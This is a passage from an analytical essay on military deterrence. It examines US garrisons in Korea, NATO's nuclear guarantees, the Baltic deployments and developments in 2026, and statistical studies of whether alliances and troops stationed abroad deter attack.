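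So the United States was willing to fight without committing itself in advance. If Stalin had known this in April, he might well have refused a third time, and the war, which killed more than 36,000 Americans and perhaps two to three million Koreans and Chinese, might not have happened. On this reading, the Americans lacked a way to make their intentions clear in 1950, and a plain, believable warning might have worked as well as a garrison. The case then supports signalling more than it supports giving up the choice of whether to fight.

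This assumes that Washington had an intention to reveal, and there is little sign that it did. According to the army history at Korean War Online, General Charles Willoughby, MacArthur's intelligence chief, received an agent's report on 10 March 1950 predicting an invasion in June. Later that month he said he expected no civil war in Korea that spring or summer. Officials who did not expect an attack had little reason to decide how they would respond to one. If asked in May whether he would fight for South Korea, Truman might honestly have said no.

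Here a binding commitment has an advantage over a signal. A government can signal only a decision it has already made, whereas a treaty or an American division on the 38th parallel would have forced Washington to decide in advance whether to defend South Korea. But a binding commitment may also draw a government into a war it would have been right to avoid. That risk would have mattered little in South Korea, because Truman chose to fight anyway.

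It is also not certain that a warning would have been enough. Gromyko and Tunkin had both predicted American intervention in 1949, more accurately than most people in Washington, and Stalin took their view seriously. By 1950 he was betting that the Americans would arrive too late, and a statement from Truman would not have brought any troops closer to Seoul. On this point Poast and Reiter have the stronger argument. Deterring an attacker that relies on speed requires convincing it that it cannot win quickly, and troops on the spot do that better than promises.

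### The troops come back

The United States had more than 300,000 troops in Korea when the fighting stopped in July 1953. It signed a defence treaty with South Korea that October but remained free to decide how to respond to an attack. Over the next few years it cut the force to two divisions, stationed between Seoul and the demilitarized zone, the strip two and a half miles wide that separates the two armies. From 1958 to 1991 the United States also kept nuclear weapons in South Korea.

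North Korea did not invade again, but it was often violent. In January 1968 it sent 31 commandos to kill the South Korean president, Park Chung Hee, and they got within half a mile of his residence. Two days later its navy captured the *Pueblo*. Dozens of American soldiers died in ambushes and firefights near the demilitarized zone in the late 1960s, and in April 1969 North Korean fighters shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft, killing all 31 men aboard. President Richard Nixon considered a retaliatory strike but decided against it.

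In August 1976 North Korean soldiers killed two American officers with axes and clubs during an argument over pruning a poplar tree in the truce village of Panmunjom. Three days later engineers cut the tree down, with infantry beside them and B-52 bombers overhead. Kim Il Sung sent a message of regret, and the crisis ended.

American deaths therefore did not lead automatically to war even in Korea, where a treaty, a large garrison and a recent war gave them more weight than they had in Beirut. The attacks are weaker evidence against the tripwire as a defence against invasion, because none of them threatened to take territory. Kim could work out from the attacks roughly how much violence Washington would tolerate, and he stayed below that level.

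Kim Il Sung may have been tempted to attack the South in the spring of 1975. In April, with South Vietnam about to fall, he told a banquet in Beijing that if war came, the Koreans would lose only the demarcation line and would gain a united country. Historians disagree about how directly he asked for help with an attack. China's leaders, who had been improving their relations with Washington since 1971, did not offer him any. As in 1949, North Korea's patron strongly influenced the outcome. Fear of the American garrison may have influenced the Chinese, but so would their wish for American support against the Soviet Union, a wish they would have had even without American troops in Korea.

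### Withdrawals that did and did not happen

Nixon had already partly repeated the 1949 withdrawal in 1971, when he removed one of the two American divisions, about 20,000 men, and left some 40,000 troops behind. This seems to have alarmed South Korea more than it emboldened the North. The North dug tunnels under the demilitarized zone but did not invade. South Korea's government responded to the withdrawal by starting a secret nuclear weapons programme, which it dropped under American pressure a few years later.

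In 1977 President Jimmy Carter announced that the remaining ground combat troops would leave over four or five years, while the air force would stay. This would have been an unusually clean test of whether a tripwire deters, because it would have removed the infantry near the border, who were the tripwire, but kept the aircraft, which accounted for much of what the Americans could add to the South's defence. Generals, members of Congress and the Japanese and South Korean governments all objected. American intelligence then concluded that the northern army was much larger than it had believed, and in July 1979 Carter suspended the plan, after fewer than 4,000 troops had gone. Eisenhower had also found it hard to bring American troops home from Europe.

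### What the garrison added

By the late 1970s American troops were only one of several obstacles to a North Korean invasion. South Korea had an army of more than half a million, with tanks, aircraft and fortified lines north of Seoul, and its economy had overtaken the North's. American bombers could reach Pyongyang from Okinawa or Guam. The North's leaders also remembered what American bombing had done to their cities between 1950 and 1953, and would have remembered it even without American troops in the South. Because these obstacles were all present at once, the long peace after 1953 cannot show how much any one of them contributed.

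The garrison probably mattered most in the first years after the armistice, when the South was poor and still rebuilding. Even then, two American divisions were strong enough to affect a battle for Seoul, so they did not deter through their vulnerability alone. Korea provides good evidence that American troops stationed in a country help prevent an invasion, but very little evidence that they do so by leaving a president no choice but to fight.

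The American force in South Korea numbered about 28,500 at the end of 2025, when Congress passed a defence act restricting cuts below that level. Its headquarters and most of its soldiers are now at Camp Humphreys, about forty miles south of Seoul, although an artillery brigade remains north of the capital. Its main task is still to deter North Korea, alongside a South Korean army many times its size. American commanders also describe it as a force for wider use in the region, with China in mind. The Pentagon's defence strategy of January 2026 gave South Korea primary responsibility for deterring the North, with more limited American support.

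Poast and Reiter cite a 2021 RAND report that called the American forces in South Korea "modest" and judged an attack most likely if the North came to believe it could win in seven days, before reinforcements arrived. Kim Il Sung had likewise told Stalin that he could win quickly, before the Americans could intervene. The North now has nuclear weapons, and since it first tested an intercontinental missile in 2017, any president who promises to defend Seoul has had to consider the risk of a nuclear strike on American cities. Presidents who promised to defend Western Europe had faced the same risk from the Soviet Union since the late 1950s.

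## NATO's nuclear guarantees and the peace in Europe

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. An American president who used nuclear weapons to save Hamburg might now lose Chicago, and the allies spent the next ten years arguing about whether any president would take that risk.

### From invasion to nuclear war

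A Soviet invasion of West Germany would first have met the American divisions stationed there. In the usual account, given by McCallion (2025) in *Grand Strategy*, these troops were there to signal to Moscow that a shooting war might lead Washington to use nuclear weapons.

If the defence began to fail, NATO's commander would have asked for permission to use short-range nuclear weapons against the advancing troops. The United States began sending these weapons to Europe in 1954, and by 1971 it kept about 7,300 nuclear weapons there, including bombs, artillery shells, missiles and mines. These weapons were backed by bombers and long-range missiles that could destroy Soviet cities. A Soviet leader would have had to ask whether anyone could stop a war once nuclear weapons were going off in Germany.

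NATO at first planned to go through these steps very quickly. MC 14/2, its 1957 strategy paper, rejected limited war with the Soviet Union. In a general war, NATO would use nuclear weapons immediately, whether or not the Soviets had done so. Ten years later the allies replaced this with "flexible response". They would first try to hold an attack with conventional forces, then escalate deliberately, perhaps with a few nuclear weapons as a warning, and only then turn to all-out nuclear war. The strategy did not specify how long the first stage should last. The Americans wanted it to be long because a conventional war would spare their cities, while the West Germans wanted it to be short because the war would be in their country.

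The American task on the ground grew too. *Book Review Roundtable* (Schake, Edelstein and colleagues, 2021) describes the original bargain of 1949 as a commitment only to liberate any ally the Soviets had occupied. After NATO set up a joint command, the aim became to defend allied territory, and by the 1970s to do so from the border between the two Germanies.

### Who could fire the weapons

Some of these arrangements reduced the president's choice. He could not have kept the American army in Germany out of the battle. Soviet troops might also have overrun nuclear storage sites within days, so his commanders would have pressed him to use the weapons before they lost them. In 1959 Eisenhower authorised a few senior commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if an attack left them no time or means to reach him.

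Under NATO's nuclear sharing arrangements, European crews also trained to deliver American warheads that stayed in American custody. That custody was sometimes weak. In 1960 members of Congress touring European bases found allied jets on alert with American bombs already on board, guarded by a single American sentry with a rifle. A determined ally could probably have taken off without American permission.

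In June 1962 Kennedy ordered coded locks for the nuclear weapons in Europe, so that nobody could arm one without a code from the American chain of command. A president who mainly wanted to bind himself might have left the weapons without locks, since a bomb that an ally or a local commander can use is harder for Moscow to discount. The locks also protected against accidents and theft, so they do not prove that Kennedy objected to binding himself, but they do show that he valued control more than the extra credibility.

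Presidents have kept that control. European aircraft and crews would still carry some of the American warheads in wartime, but Rühle (2026) points out in *U.S. Extended Nuclear Deterrence* that the president alone would decide whether to use them. Rühle, who worked for NATO for more than thirty years, thinks "nuclear guarantee" is the wrong name. In his view, the United States has promised only that it will not rule out a nuclear response to an attack on its allies.

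### New York for Paris

When Kennedy visited Paris in 1961, the French president, Charles de Gaulle, asked whether he would really trade New York for Paris. Kennedy's assurances did not persuade him. France had tested its first atomic bomb the year before, and in 1966 de Gaulle took French forces out of NATO's joint command, though France remained in the alliance. French strategists argued that a country could credibly threaten a suicidal nuclear war only to defend itself. They also thought a small arsenal would be enough, because it only had to destroy more than an invader would gain by conquering France.

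Britain, which had tested a bomb in 1952, was more tactful about American promises. Its governments said they trusted Washington but described their own weapons as a "second centre of decision". A Soviet leader who believed the Americans would stay out of a war would still have to worry about British nuclear weapons. When Britain bought American Polaris missiles in 1962, it assigned them to NATO but reserved the right to use them independently if its supreme national interests were at stake.

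The worked example supports the British argument. The attacker in it holds back if it sees at least a 10 per cent chance of war. Suppose it sees only a 4 per cent chance of a nuclear response from each of Washington, London and Paris. If the three decisions are independent, the chance that at least one of them responds is 1 − 0.96³, or about 11.5 per cent, which is just enough to deter the attacker. The calculation overstates what the British and French forces added, because a British or French strike would have done less damage than an American one and the three governments would have influenced one another.

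Denis Healey, the British defence secretary for much of the 1960s, thought that a 5 per cent chance of American retaliation would deter the Russians but that it would take a 95 per cent chance to reassure the European allies. By Schelling's formula, 5 per cent is enough if the attacker would lose nineteen times what it hoped to gain, as it easily would have in a nuclear war. Much of what Washington did next was meant to convince the Europeans, who in Healey's view were harder to persuade than the Soviets.

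Ivo Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO, describes these efforts in a *Foreign Affairs* essay, published in Russian by ИноСМИ as *Европа оказалась в “ядерном тупике”. Для выхода из него нужен смелый план* (2026). One American proposal was a fleet with about 200 nuclear missiles that the allies would own and run together. The president would still have decided whether to fire them, so the fleet would not have resolved de Gaulle's question, and the allies eventually dropped the idea. They settled for a Nuclear Planning Group, in which European governments could influence American nuclear plans, and gave up building their own nuclear weapons. Rühle adds that West Germany signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 only on the condition that American protection continued.

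Washington also tried to make its nuclear threat less suicidal to carry out. It encouraged larger conventional forces and looked for ways to fight a nuclear war that would hit military targets and spare cities. McCallion is sceptical of the second approach. He cites Dean Rusk, Kennedy's secretary of state, who later imagined a president telephoning the Soviet leader to explain that the missiles on their way would hit only military targets, and to suggest a short call so that the Soviet leader had time to reach his shelter.

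The allies also worried that the Americans might keep their promise. According to Schake and colleagues, when Dulles promised Konrad Adenauer, West Germany's chancellor, that the United States would go as far as nuclear war over Berlin, Adenauer replied, "Good god, no! Not for Berlin!"

### Caution, memory and provocation

The historian John Lewis Gaddis gave this period its best-known name in his article *The Long Peace* (1986). He thought the peace had several causes. The division of power between two large states was simple and stable, and the two depended so little on each other that they seldom quarreled over trade. Satellites let each side see what the other was building. Nuclear weapons made leaders on both sides more careful because, unlike leaders in 1914, they could not imagine that a great war would go well. The two governments also developed unwritten rules, such as staying out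 of each other's sphere of influence and tolerating oddities like West Berlin.

If nuclear caution kept the peace, leaders should have become more careful as the arsenals grew, and private records should show that they were afraid. Some good evidence supports both. The Soviet general Andrian Danilevich recalled a 1972 exercise in which the general staff told the leadership that an American first strike would kill 80 million Soviet citizens. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, then had to press a button to launch three missiles with dummy warheads. By Danilevich's account, he turned pale, his hand trembled, and he kept asking his defence minister whether this was really only an exercise.

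McCallion also attributes the peace mainly to nuclear caution, and notes that conventional wars between nuclear states have been rare. His main example is the short 1999 Kargil war between India and Pakistan. But he concludes from this that the United States should give up many of its guarantees, because its wealthy allies could now defend themselves, if necessary with their own nuclear weapons.

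The political scientist John Mueller thought nuclear weapons had made almost no difference to the peace in Europe. In *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), he argued that the experience of the Second World War was already enough to deter everyone from another. The Soviet Union had lost some 27 million people, had gained an empire in Eastern Europe, and hoped to spread communism through revolution rather than by invading the West. It also knew that the United States could outproduce it in a long war. Mueller compared a nuclear war to a jump from the fiftieth floor and a conventional world war to a jump from the fifth. He thought the first was more frightening, but that hardly anyone content with life would choose either.

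On this view, the Soviet Union should have been cautious in Europe even before the nuclear danger became extreme, and it was. In the late 1940s the United States had brought most of its soldiers home and had only a small stock of atomic bombs, yet Stalin did not attack Western Europe. But the United States had a nuclear monopoly until 1949, so we cannot tell from those years what he would have done if it had not.

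A weakness in Mueller's argument is that a leader who dreads a world war may still start a small one if he expects to win it quickly. Robert Jervis, another political scientist, made roughly this objection, and Stalin's bet on a quick victory in Korea supports it. Memories of 1945 could restrain a Soviet leader in Europe only if he expected an attack there to lead to another world war, and the American divisions in the way gave him little reason to expect anything else.

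The Soviet Union used its army when it expected no American resistance, invading Hungary in 1956, Czechoslovakia in 1968 and Afghanistan in 1979. The comparison with West Germany is imperfect, because in each case the Soviet Union was trying to rescue a communist government next door, and West Germany had none. But the invasions are strong evidence that Soviet leaders were still willing to use military force.

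Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein blame both sides' threats for much of the Cold War's danger. In *We All Lost the Cold War* (1994) they distinguish the fear of nuclear war, which made leaders cautious, from the strategy of deterrence, meaning the build-ups and threats governments used to look resolute. They think the strategy often provoked the behaviour it was supposed to prevent. If they are right, crises should tend to follow shows of strength.

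NATO's nuclear guarantee had a part in the Cuban missile crisis. After Sputnik, the United States offered its allies medium-range missiles to reassure them, and in the early 1960s it put some in Turkey. Khrushchev resented these missiles, and they were one of his reasons for sending Soviet missiles to Cuba. He also wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government and catch up with the much larger American arsenal. Kennedy ended the crisis partly by secretly promising to remove the missiles from Turkey. The guarantee may also have contributed to the second Berlin crisis. The historian Marc Trachtenberg argues in *A Constructed Peace* (1999) that Khrushchev started that crisis largely because he feared that West Germany would get control of nuclear weapons, and the loose custody of American bombs gave him some reason for this fear.

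Lebow and Stein's argument explains the 1970s less well. NATO had thousands of nuclear weapons in Europe then, yet relations there were the calmest of the Cold War. The argument works better for new deployments and sudden threats than for forces that have been in place for years. It is also relevant to whether the peace was worth the risk. In November 1983 NATO staffs rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and the Soviet Union put some of its aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. Historians disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were, but a routine rehearsal of NATO's guarantee had made Soviet forces readier for nuclear war.

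### What the Warsaw Pact planned

After 1989 historians gained access to many of the Warsaw Pact's military papers in Eastern Europe. Under a 1964 Czechoslovak war plan, which the historian Petr Luňák published, the Czechoslovak army would advance across southern Germany after both sides had used nuclear weapons, and reach Lyon in about nine days. In 2005 the Polish government released the maps of a 1979 exercise, now usually called Seven Days to the River Rhine. In its scenario, NATO dropped nuclear weapons along the Vistula to stop Soviet reinforcements from crossing Poland, and the Warsaw Pact bombed targets in West Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands and Denmark before advancing.

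Both documents assume that NATO attacks first. Vojtech Mastny, who helped collect and edit the Pact's records, concluded that Soviet leaders had no intention of starting a major war in Europe and that Western nuclear deterrence was therefore largely irrelevant, which supports Mueller. But communist officers could hardly have written that their own side was the aggressor, so the assumption may have been a formality, and a plan to reach Lyon after a NATO attack would also have worked if NATO had not attacked.

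The war plans are weaker evidence of nuclear caution than Brezhnev's trembling hand. The officers who wrote them expected troops to march through radioactive ruins at a steady pace, as if nuclear weapons were very large artillery. If the generals had been in charge, the size of the arsenals might not have restrained them much. The restraint seems to have come from the politicians, who would have had to order the war.

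The plans give even less support to the idea that the president's lack of choice kept the peace. If it had, the Soviets should have become bolder as American cities became more vulnerable and the nuclear promise became harder to believe. The second Berlin crisis did begin a year after Sputnik, which fits this pattern. But by the 1970s the Soviet Union could have destroyed every large American city, yet it put less pressure on Western Europe than it had under Khrushchev. Either the Soviets had no wish to attack or, as Healey thought, a small chance of nuclear war was enough to stop them.

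The American army in Germany probably helped keep the peace, because it was a commitment that was hard to escape and it made it obvious that an invasion would mean war with the United States. But the Americans never bound themselves to the nuclear part of the guarantee, and the peace still lasted.

### The Baltic states

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania joined NATO in 2004. They are small, they border Russia or its ally Belarus, and only a narrow strip of land connects them to Poland, so defending them poses much the same military problem as defending West Berlin did. After Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014, NATO sent a multinational battalion to each of them and to Poland. The four battalions arrived in 2017 and had about 4,500 soldiers in total. Britain led the one in Estonia, Canada the one in Latvia, Germany the one in Lithuania and the United States the one in Poland, and other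 allies contributed smaller units. Russia could have overwhelmed any of these battalions, but only by killing soldiers from several NATO countries.

Analysts doubted that so small a force would be enough even before it arrived. In 2014 and 2015, David Shlapak and Michael Johnson of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran a series of war games in which Russia invaded the Baltic states. *Reinforcing Deterrence on NATO's Eastern Flank* (2016) reports that the Russian side reached the outskirts of Tallinn or Riga within 60 hours in every game. NATO would then have had to choose between a bloody counterattack, nuclear threats and accepting the loss. Shlapak and Johnson estimated that about seven brigades, three with heavy armour, could prevent such a quick defeat if they were ready when the war began. A brigade usually has 3,000 to 5,000 soldiers, so this was several times what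 NATO sent.

The games tested Russia's capabilities, not its intentions, and Russia has not attacked the Baltic states. But it invaded Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014 and 2022, and neither country had a NATO guarantee. This is some evidence that membership deters, although Russian leaders also cared more about Ukraine than about Estonia. It is not evidence that the battalions deter, since the Baltic states were just as peaceful without them between 2004 and 2017.

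NATO's attitude to small forces changed after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. That June the Estonian prime minister, Kaja Kallas, complained that under the existing plans Russia would overrun her country and NATO would liberate it only after 180 days. Those plans were close to the original bargain of 1949. Russian soldiers had by then killed civilians during a few weeks of occupying Bucha, near Kyiv, and few Estonians would have found the promise of later liberation reassuring. At a summit in Madrid the same month, the allies agreed to enlarge the battalions to brigades where necessary. They also set up four more battalions farther south, in Slovakia, Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria.

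Germany has gone furthest. Daily Baltic's *Germany plans to move most brigade troops to Lithuania in 2027* (2026) reports that the German brigade will have about 2,000 soldiers and civilian staff by the end of 2026 and nearly 5,000 a year later, with most arriving in the second half of 2027. The German defence minister, Boris Pistorius, visited Lithuania on 1 December to review the preparations (ABC News, *Germany prepares to deploy almost 5,000 troops in Lithuania next year*, 2026). A full armoured brigade could slow an invasion, especially beside the Lithuanian army, so it is more than a tripwire, but it is much smaller than the force Shlapak and Johnson wanted for the region. NATO has evidently moved towards Reiter and Poast's view that foreign troops deter best when they can prevent a quick victory, though several of its eastern members still host only a battalion.

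### The American and French guarantees in late 2026

The US defence strategy of January 2026 promised to keep extending nuclear deterrence to NATO but expected the allies to take the main responsibility for conventional defence (*Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes*, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). Celeste Wallander, a former Pentagon official, considers this division of labour dangerous, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026). She argues that if the United States seemed unwilling to fight a conventional war in Europe, Russia might start one, and the president would then have to concede Russia's gains or use nuclear weapons. Kennedy asked Congress for more soldiers in 1961 to avoid almost exactly this choice.

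In June the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a six-month review of American forces in Europe (CBS News, *Hegseth announces review of U.S. forces in Europe, blasts "shameful" NATO allies*, 2026). The allies feared losing as many as 25,000 of the roughly 80,000 troops. By mid-November they expected a cut of about 5,000, according to a Bloomberg report, *Pentagon eyes smaller troop cuts across Europe in reversal* (The Straits Times, 2026). Most would come from Germany, while the countries nearest Russia would get more American troops. The allies had raised their defence spending, and the Pentagon had noticed how much it relied on European bases for the war with Iran. President Donald Trump would make the final decision.

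In 2025 Congress passed a law that bars the Pentagon from going below 76,000 troops in Europe unless it consults the allies and analyses the risks. A cut of 5,000 from 80,000 would leave 75,000, just under that limit. The law makes it harder to bring troops home in peacetime, but it does not oblige any president to fight.

Many Europeans no longer take the American promise for granted. Daalder describes a meeting in early 2026 where someone asked senior European diplomats who still believed that the United States would defend them if they were attacked, and nobody raised a hand. The Dickey Center's *Lind/Press in Foreign Affairs* (2026) summarises an essay in which Jennifer Lind and Daryl Press argue that the nuclear umbrella is losing its credibility, and that allies may rush to build their own weapons if Washington does not reform it. Rühle replies that they are asking the wrong question.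 He writes that no president would ever have agreed in advance to trade New York for London, and that the guarantee worked because nobody defined it so categorically. That is a fair description of the Cold War, but it does little to reassure diplomats who doubt that the Americans would fight at all.

France has offered a partial substitute. In a speech on 2 March 2026, President Emmanuel Macron announced that France would enlarge its nuclear forces and outlined a possible European deterrent built around them (Tabatabai and Drennan, 2026, *The Europeanization of Deterrence*). His policy of "forward deterrence" includes talks with interested allies, joint exercises and occasional visits by French nuclear-capable aircraft to allied bases. By July, one of these aircraft, a Rafale, had stayed at a German air base near Cologne, according to *Backed by France, Macron sees Germany as nuclear-deterrence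 ‘vanguard’ in Europe* (Höller, 2026).

Britain and France agreed in July 2025 to work more closely on nuclear matters, partly because of uncertainty about the United States (CNA, *British jets join French nuclear exercise for first time, France says*, 2026). In October 2026, British fighters escorted French Rafales on a simulated nuclear strike for the first time. An analyst called this a revolution for a French force that had always operated alone (quoted in Ruitenberg, *France, UK carry out joint airborne nuclear-strike exercise for first time*, 2026). Sweden held its first nuclear-deterrence exercise with France in November, without real nuclear weapons (Ruitenberg, *France and Sweden hold first joint nuclear-deterrence exercise*, 2026).

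The French president alone would still decide whether to use the weapons, so Germans and Swedes have as much reason to doubt him as de Gaulle had to doubt Kennedy. The aircraft deploy only temporarily, which commits France less than a permanent base would. But the French promise can be useful without being fully believable. If Moscow sees even a small chance that France would respond, that adds to whatever chance it sees of an American response, as in Healey's day. The combined chance could still fall if Washington took the French offer as a reason to do less. Rühle expects allied governments to continue to trust the American umbrella as long as Washington does not question it and keeps more than a token conventional force in Europe.

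## What statistics say about alliances and troops stationed abroad

In Berlin, Korea and NATO Europe, a treaty, a garrison, nuclear weapons and cautious leaders were usually present together. Political scientists have tried to separate their effects by comparing many countries over many years. They test the second premise, that an attack would otherwise have been likely, by asking whether countries with a defence pact or a foreign garrison faced fewer challenges than similar countries without one. They test the third, that it was the removal of choice that deterred attack, by comparing different kinds of commitment.

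Most of these studies count militarised interstate disputes, a category that runs from an official threat to a full war. Few of these disputes resemble the invasion of 1950. *Understanding the Deterrent Impact of U.S. Overseas Forces* (Frederick, Watts and colleagues, 2020), a RAND study, counts 2,056 cases between 1946 and 2010 in which one state was in a dispute with another in a given year. Only 146 were wars, and 630 involved only threats or displays of force. One such threat came in 2005, when Taiwan said it might board a Chinese surveillance ship. So a commitment that reduces the number of disputes does not necessarily prevent invasions.

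### Selection effects

Governments choose where to send troops and whom to protect for reasons that also affect the risk of an attack. The resulting distortion, which social scientists call a selection effect, can hide a real benefit or create a false one, as the invented figures in the table show. In the upper half, troops halve the risk of attack everywhere, but governments send most of them to dangerous borders. In the lower half, guarantees do nothing, but governments give most of them to allies they would obviously defend anyway, and attackers already leave those allies alone.

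| Invented allies | Attacked, with the commitment | Attacked, without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Troops that halve the risk** | | |
| Dangerous border | 16 of 160 (10%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| Quiet border | 1 of 40 (2.5%) | 8 of 160 (5%) |
| All | 17 of 200 (8.5%) | 16 of 200 (8%) |
| **Guarantees that do nothing** | | |
| Vital ally | 8 of 160 (5%) | 2 of 40 (5%) |
| Less important ally | 8 of 40 (20%) | 32 of 160 (20%) |
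| All | 16 of 200 (8%) | 34 of 200 (17%) |

A reader who saw only the totals would wrongly conclude that the troops were useless and that the guarantees cut the risk by half.

A researcher can partly correct the first error by comparing allies in similar danger, because there are records of past disputes, territorial claims and the balance of forces. The second error is harder to correct because that requires knowing how much the defender would have cared about an ally if it had never promised anything. In *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence*, Matthew Slack, an American air force officer, cites the political scientist Vesna Danilovic's finding that a great power's stake in a region, such as its trade and old colonial ties there, strongly signals whether it would fight. If she is right, some of the deterrence credited to treaties comes from those interests.

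Fearon pointed out a further problem with studies of crises. An opponent who threatens an ally despite a well-known treaty has already taken the treaty into account. The challengers in the crises researchers observe are therefore unusually determined, and a treaty can look useless against them even if it deterred most others.

### Defence pacts

In *Do Alliances Deter Aggression?* (2003), Leeds studied pairs of states from 1816 to 1944. A state was less likely to start a dispute if its target had allies pledged to defend it, and more likely to if its own allies had promised to join an attack or stay neutral. Jesse Johnson and Leeds extended the research to the whole world from 1816 to 2001. They found that countries with defence pacts were less likely to be attacked and no more likely to attack others, according to a Rice University announcement, *Study shows that defensive military alliances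 enhance peace* (2011). The second result is some evidence against the worry that a protected ally will become reckless, which American senators had about Syngman Rhee.

Johnson and Leeds counted only pacts that would have applied against the particular challenger, and they left out secret ones, which cannot deter anyone. If a treaty obliged only one side to help, they counted it only for the side that would receive the help. Williams (2026), in *Alliances and War*, an online textbook chapter, used a cruder measure for 1816 to 2014, recording only whether a country had a defence pact with anyone outside the pair. He found no significant relationship between such pacts and attacks. He suspects that the crude measure explains this result. That is plausible, since a treaty that applies only to a German attack gives Japan no reason to hold back.

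Kenwick, Vasquez and Powers (2015), in *Do Alliances Really Deter*, divided the record into ten-year periods, noted whether a country formed an alliance in the fifth year, and compared levels of conflict before and after. They concluded that defence pacts do not generally deter conflict and may provoke it. Leeds and Johnson, in *Theory, data, and deterrence* (2017), replied that their own finding holds under many of their critics' changes in method.

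Comparing a country with itself before and after an alliance removes the effect of whatever stays constant, such as geography. But governments often sign alliances because they see danger coming, so conflict may rise afterwards even if the alliance keeps it lower than it would have been. The comparison can also overstate an alliance's effect. South Korea signed its treaty with the United States about two months after the armistice, so almost any count would show less conflict after the treaty than before it. Johnson and Leeds avoid this problem by looking at every year in which a pact was in force, but their method is less able to rule out the possibility that protected countries were safer to begin with.

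*When Do Defensive Alliances Provoke Rather than Deter?* uses a formal model to argue that both sides of the debate included cases that cannot settle the question. A re-analysis of their data suggests that alliances provoke only when the two opposing sides have no recent history of conflict or alliances, and deter when they do. South Korea's treaty and the North Atlantic Treaty both belong to the group in which pacts seem to deter, because the two Koreas had just fought a war when the first was signed and the Soviet Union was still blockading Berlin when the second was. The same result would be a reason not to rush into an alliance against a country with which one has never quarrelled.

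Williams still called the dispute unsettled in 2026, a year after another attempt to resolve it. In *The window before*, Benson and Smith (2025) study the long process of putting an alliance into effect, which has to happen before the alliance can deter. This delay could reconcile some of the earlier findings, because a study of the years just after signing would observe an alliance at its weakest. West Germany was in roughly this position in the early 1950s, when its allies feared a Soviet attack before it could rearm.

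Adding more promises may not help either. In a master's thesis covering 199 states from 1960 to 2000, Huang (2025) measured how much help a country could expect from overlapping defence treaties. An increase of one standard deviation in this backup was associated with a rise of about 23 per cent in the yearly risk of a dispute, but only if at least one of the extra treaties involved deep military cooperation. Huang thinks backups concentrated in an old rivalry can signal that a confrontation is near. But states in an old rivalry have more reason to collect allies, so the danger may be causing the treaties.

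### Troops in the country and troops nearby

Gartzke and Kagotani tested their argument about flexibility on 45 American allies between 1950 and 2001. For each ally in each year, they calculated the share of its rivals that started a dispute with it, which averaged 17 per cent. They then compared the effect of American troops on the ally's own soil with that of American troops in other countries, giving those troops less weight the farther they were from the ally.

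Gartzke and Kagotani used an unusual measure of troops, comparing growth in spending on troops in each country with growth in the overall budget to capture how high a priority each ally was. If spending on troops in one country grew by 2 per cent while the overall budget grew by 6 per cent, that country scored −4. An increase of 100 points for troops on an ally's soil lowered the odds of a dispute by about 9 per cent, while the same increase for troops nearby tripled the odds. Gartzke and Kagotani conclude that "discretion is incompatible with deterrence", because a rival cannot tell whom the nearby troops would defend.

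The second effect is large because it assumes a 100-point difference in the nearby score, which seldom changes by that much. A more typical difference, of about 17 points, would raise the odds by about a fifth. The measure is also a poor guide to the size of a garrison. The quarter of a million Americans in West Germany would score close to zero in any year when spending on them kept pace with the total. One ally scored 141,739 in a single year, presumably because the United States had hardly any troops there the year before. The results therefore reflect changes in American attention more than the deterrent value of a long-standing garrison.

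The result for troops on an ally's soil also weakens when Gartzke and Kagotani compare each ally only with itself over time. This removes any lasting difference between allies, including how much the United States cared about them, which partly corrects the second error in the table. The estimated benefit shrinks by about a fifth and becomes too uncertain to distinguish from zero. They prefer their original method because few individual allies differed significantly from the rest, but this is a weak reason, since many small differences can add up to a large distortion. The estimated harm from troops nearby still appears with the stricter method.

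Frederick and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about location. They studied pairs of states that could realistically have fought each other and recorded which kinds of American forces were in or near the potential target a year earlier. They excluded troops already fighting a war and separated minor disputes (threats and displays of force) from serious ones (the use of force and war).

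| American forces | Near the ally | In the ally |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy ground forces, such as tanks and artillery | Fewer serious disputes and fewer wars | Fewer serious disputes, but somewhat more minor ones |
| Light ground forces, such as infantry and paratroopers | No clear effect | More disputes, especially minor ones |
| Separate air defence units | Fewer disputes, mainly minor ones | Fewer minor disputes |
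| Fighter aircraft | Fewer minor disputes but more serious ones | No consistent effect |
| Aircraft carriers | No clear effect | Not applicable |

Serious disputes occurred in about 3 per cent of the cases. The equivalent of 100,000 heavy ground troops near the target was associated with roughly half that risk. Heavy ground forces nearby were also the only kind of force that Frederick and colleagues could clearly link to fewer wars.

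They used propensity scores to reduce the distortion that arises because the United States sends troops to dangerous places. These scores estimate how likely a country was to receive American troops, given its circumstances, so that researchers can compare countries with similar chances of receiving them. This is probably the best treatment of the first error in any of the troop studies. They acknowledge that the second error may remain. Their models account for alliances but may not capture how central Western Europe was to American strategy, and that importance could have deterred the Soviet Union regardless of the troops there.

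Some of the results depend on very few countries. West Germany largely accounts for the benefit of heavy forces inside an ally, so the statistics add less to the history of Cold War Europe than the large number of observations suggests. Japan accounts for nearly all of the apparent harm from light forces. It has hosted many American light troops since 1945 and has often been the target in minor disputes with North Korea, the Soviet Union and later Russia. Nobody can tell from this one country whether light troops elsewhere would have the same effect.

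The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. Gartzke and Kagotani count every kind of dispute as the same outcome, so even a verbal confrontation at sea is a failure of deterrence. They also measure changes in spending, while Frederick and colleagues measure the number and capabilities of troops. Nearby forces could leave rivals unsure enough to probe, while the tanks among those forces discourage anyone from starting a war.

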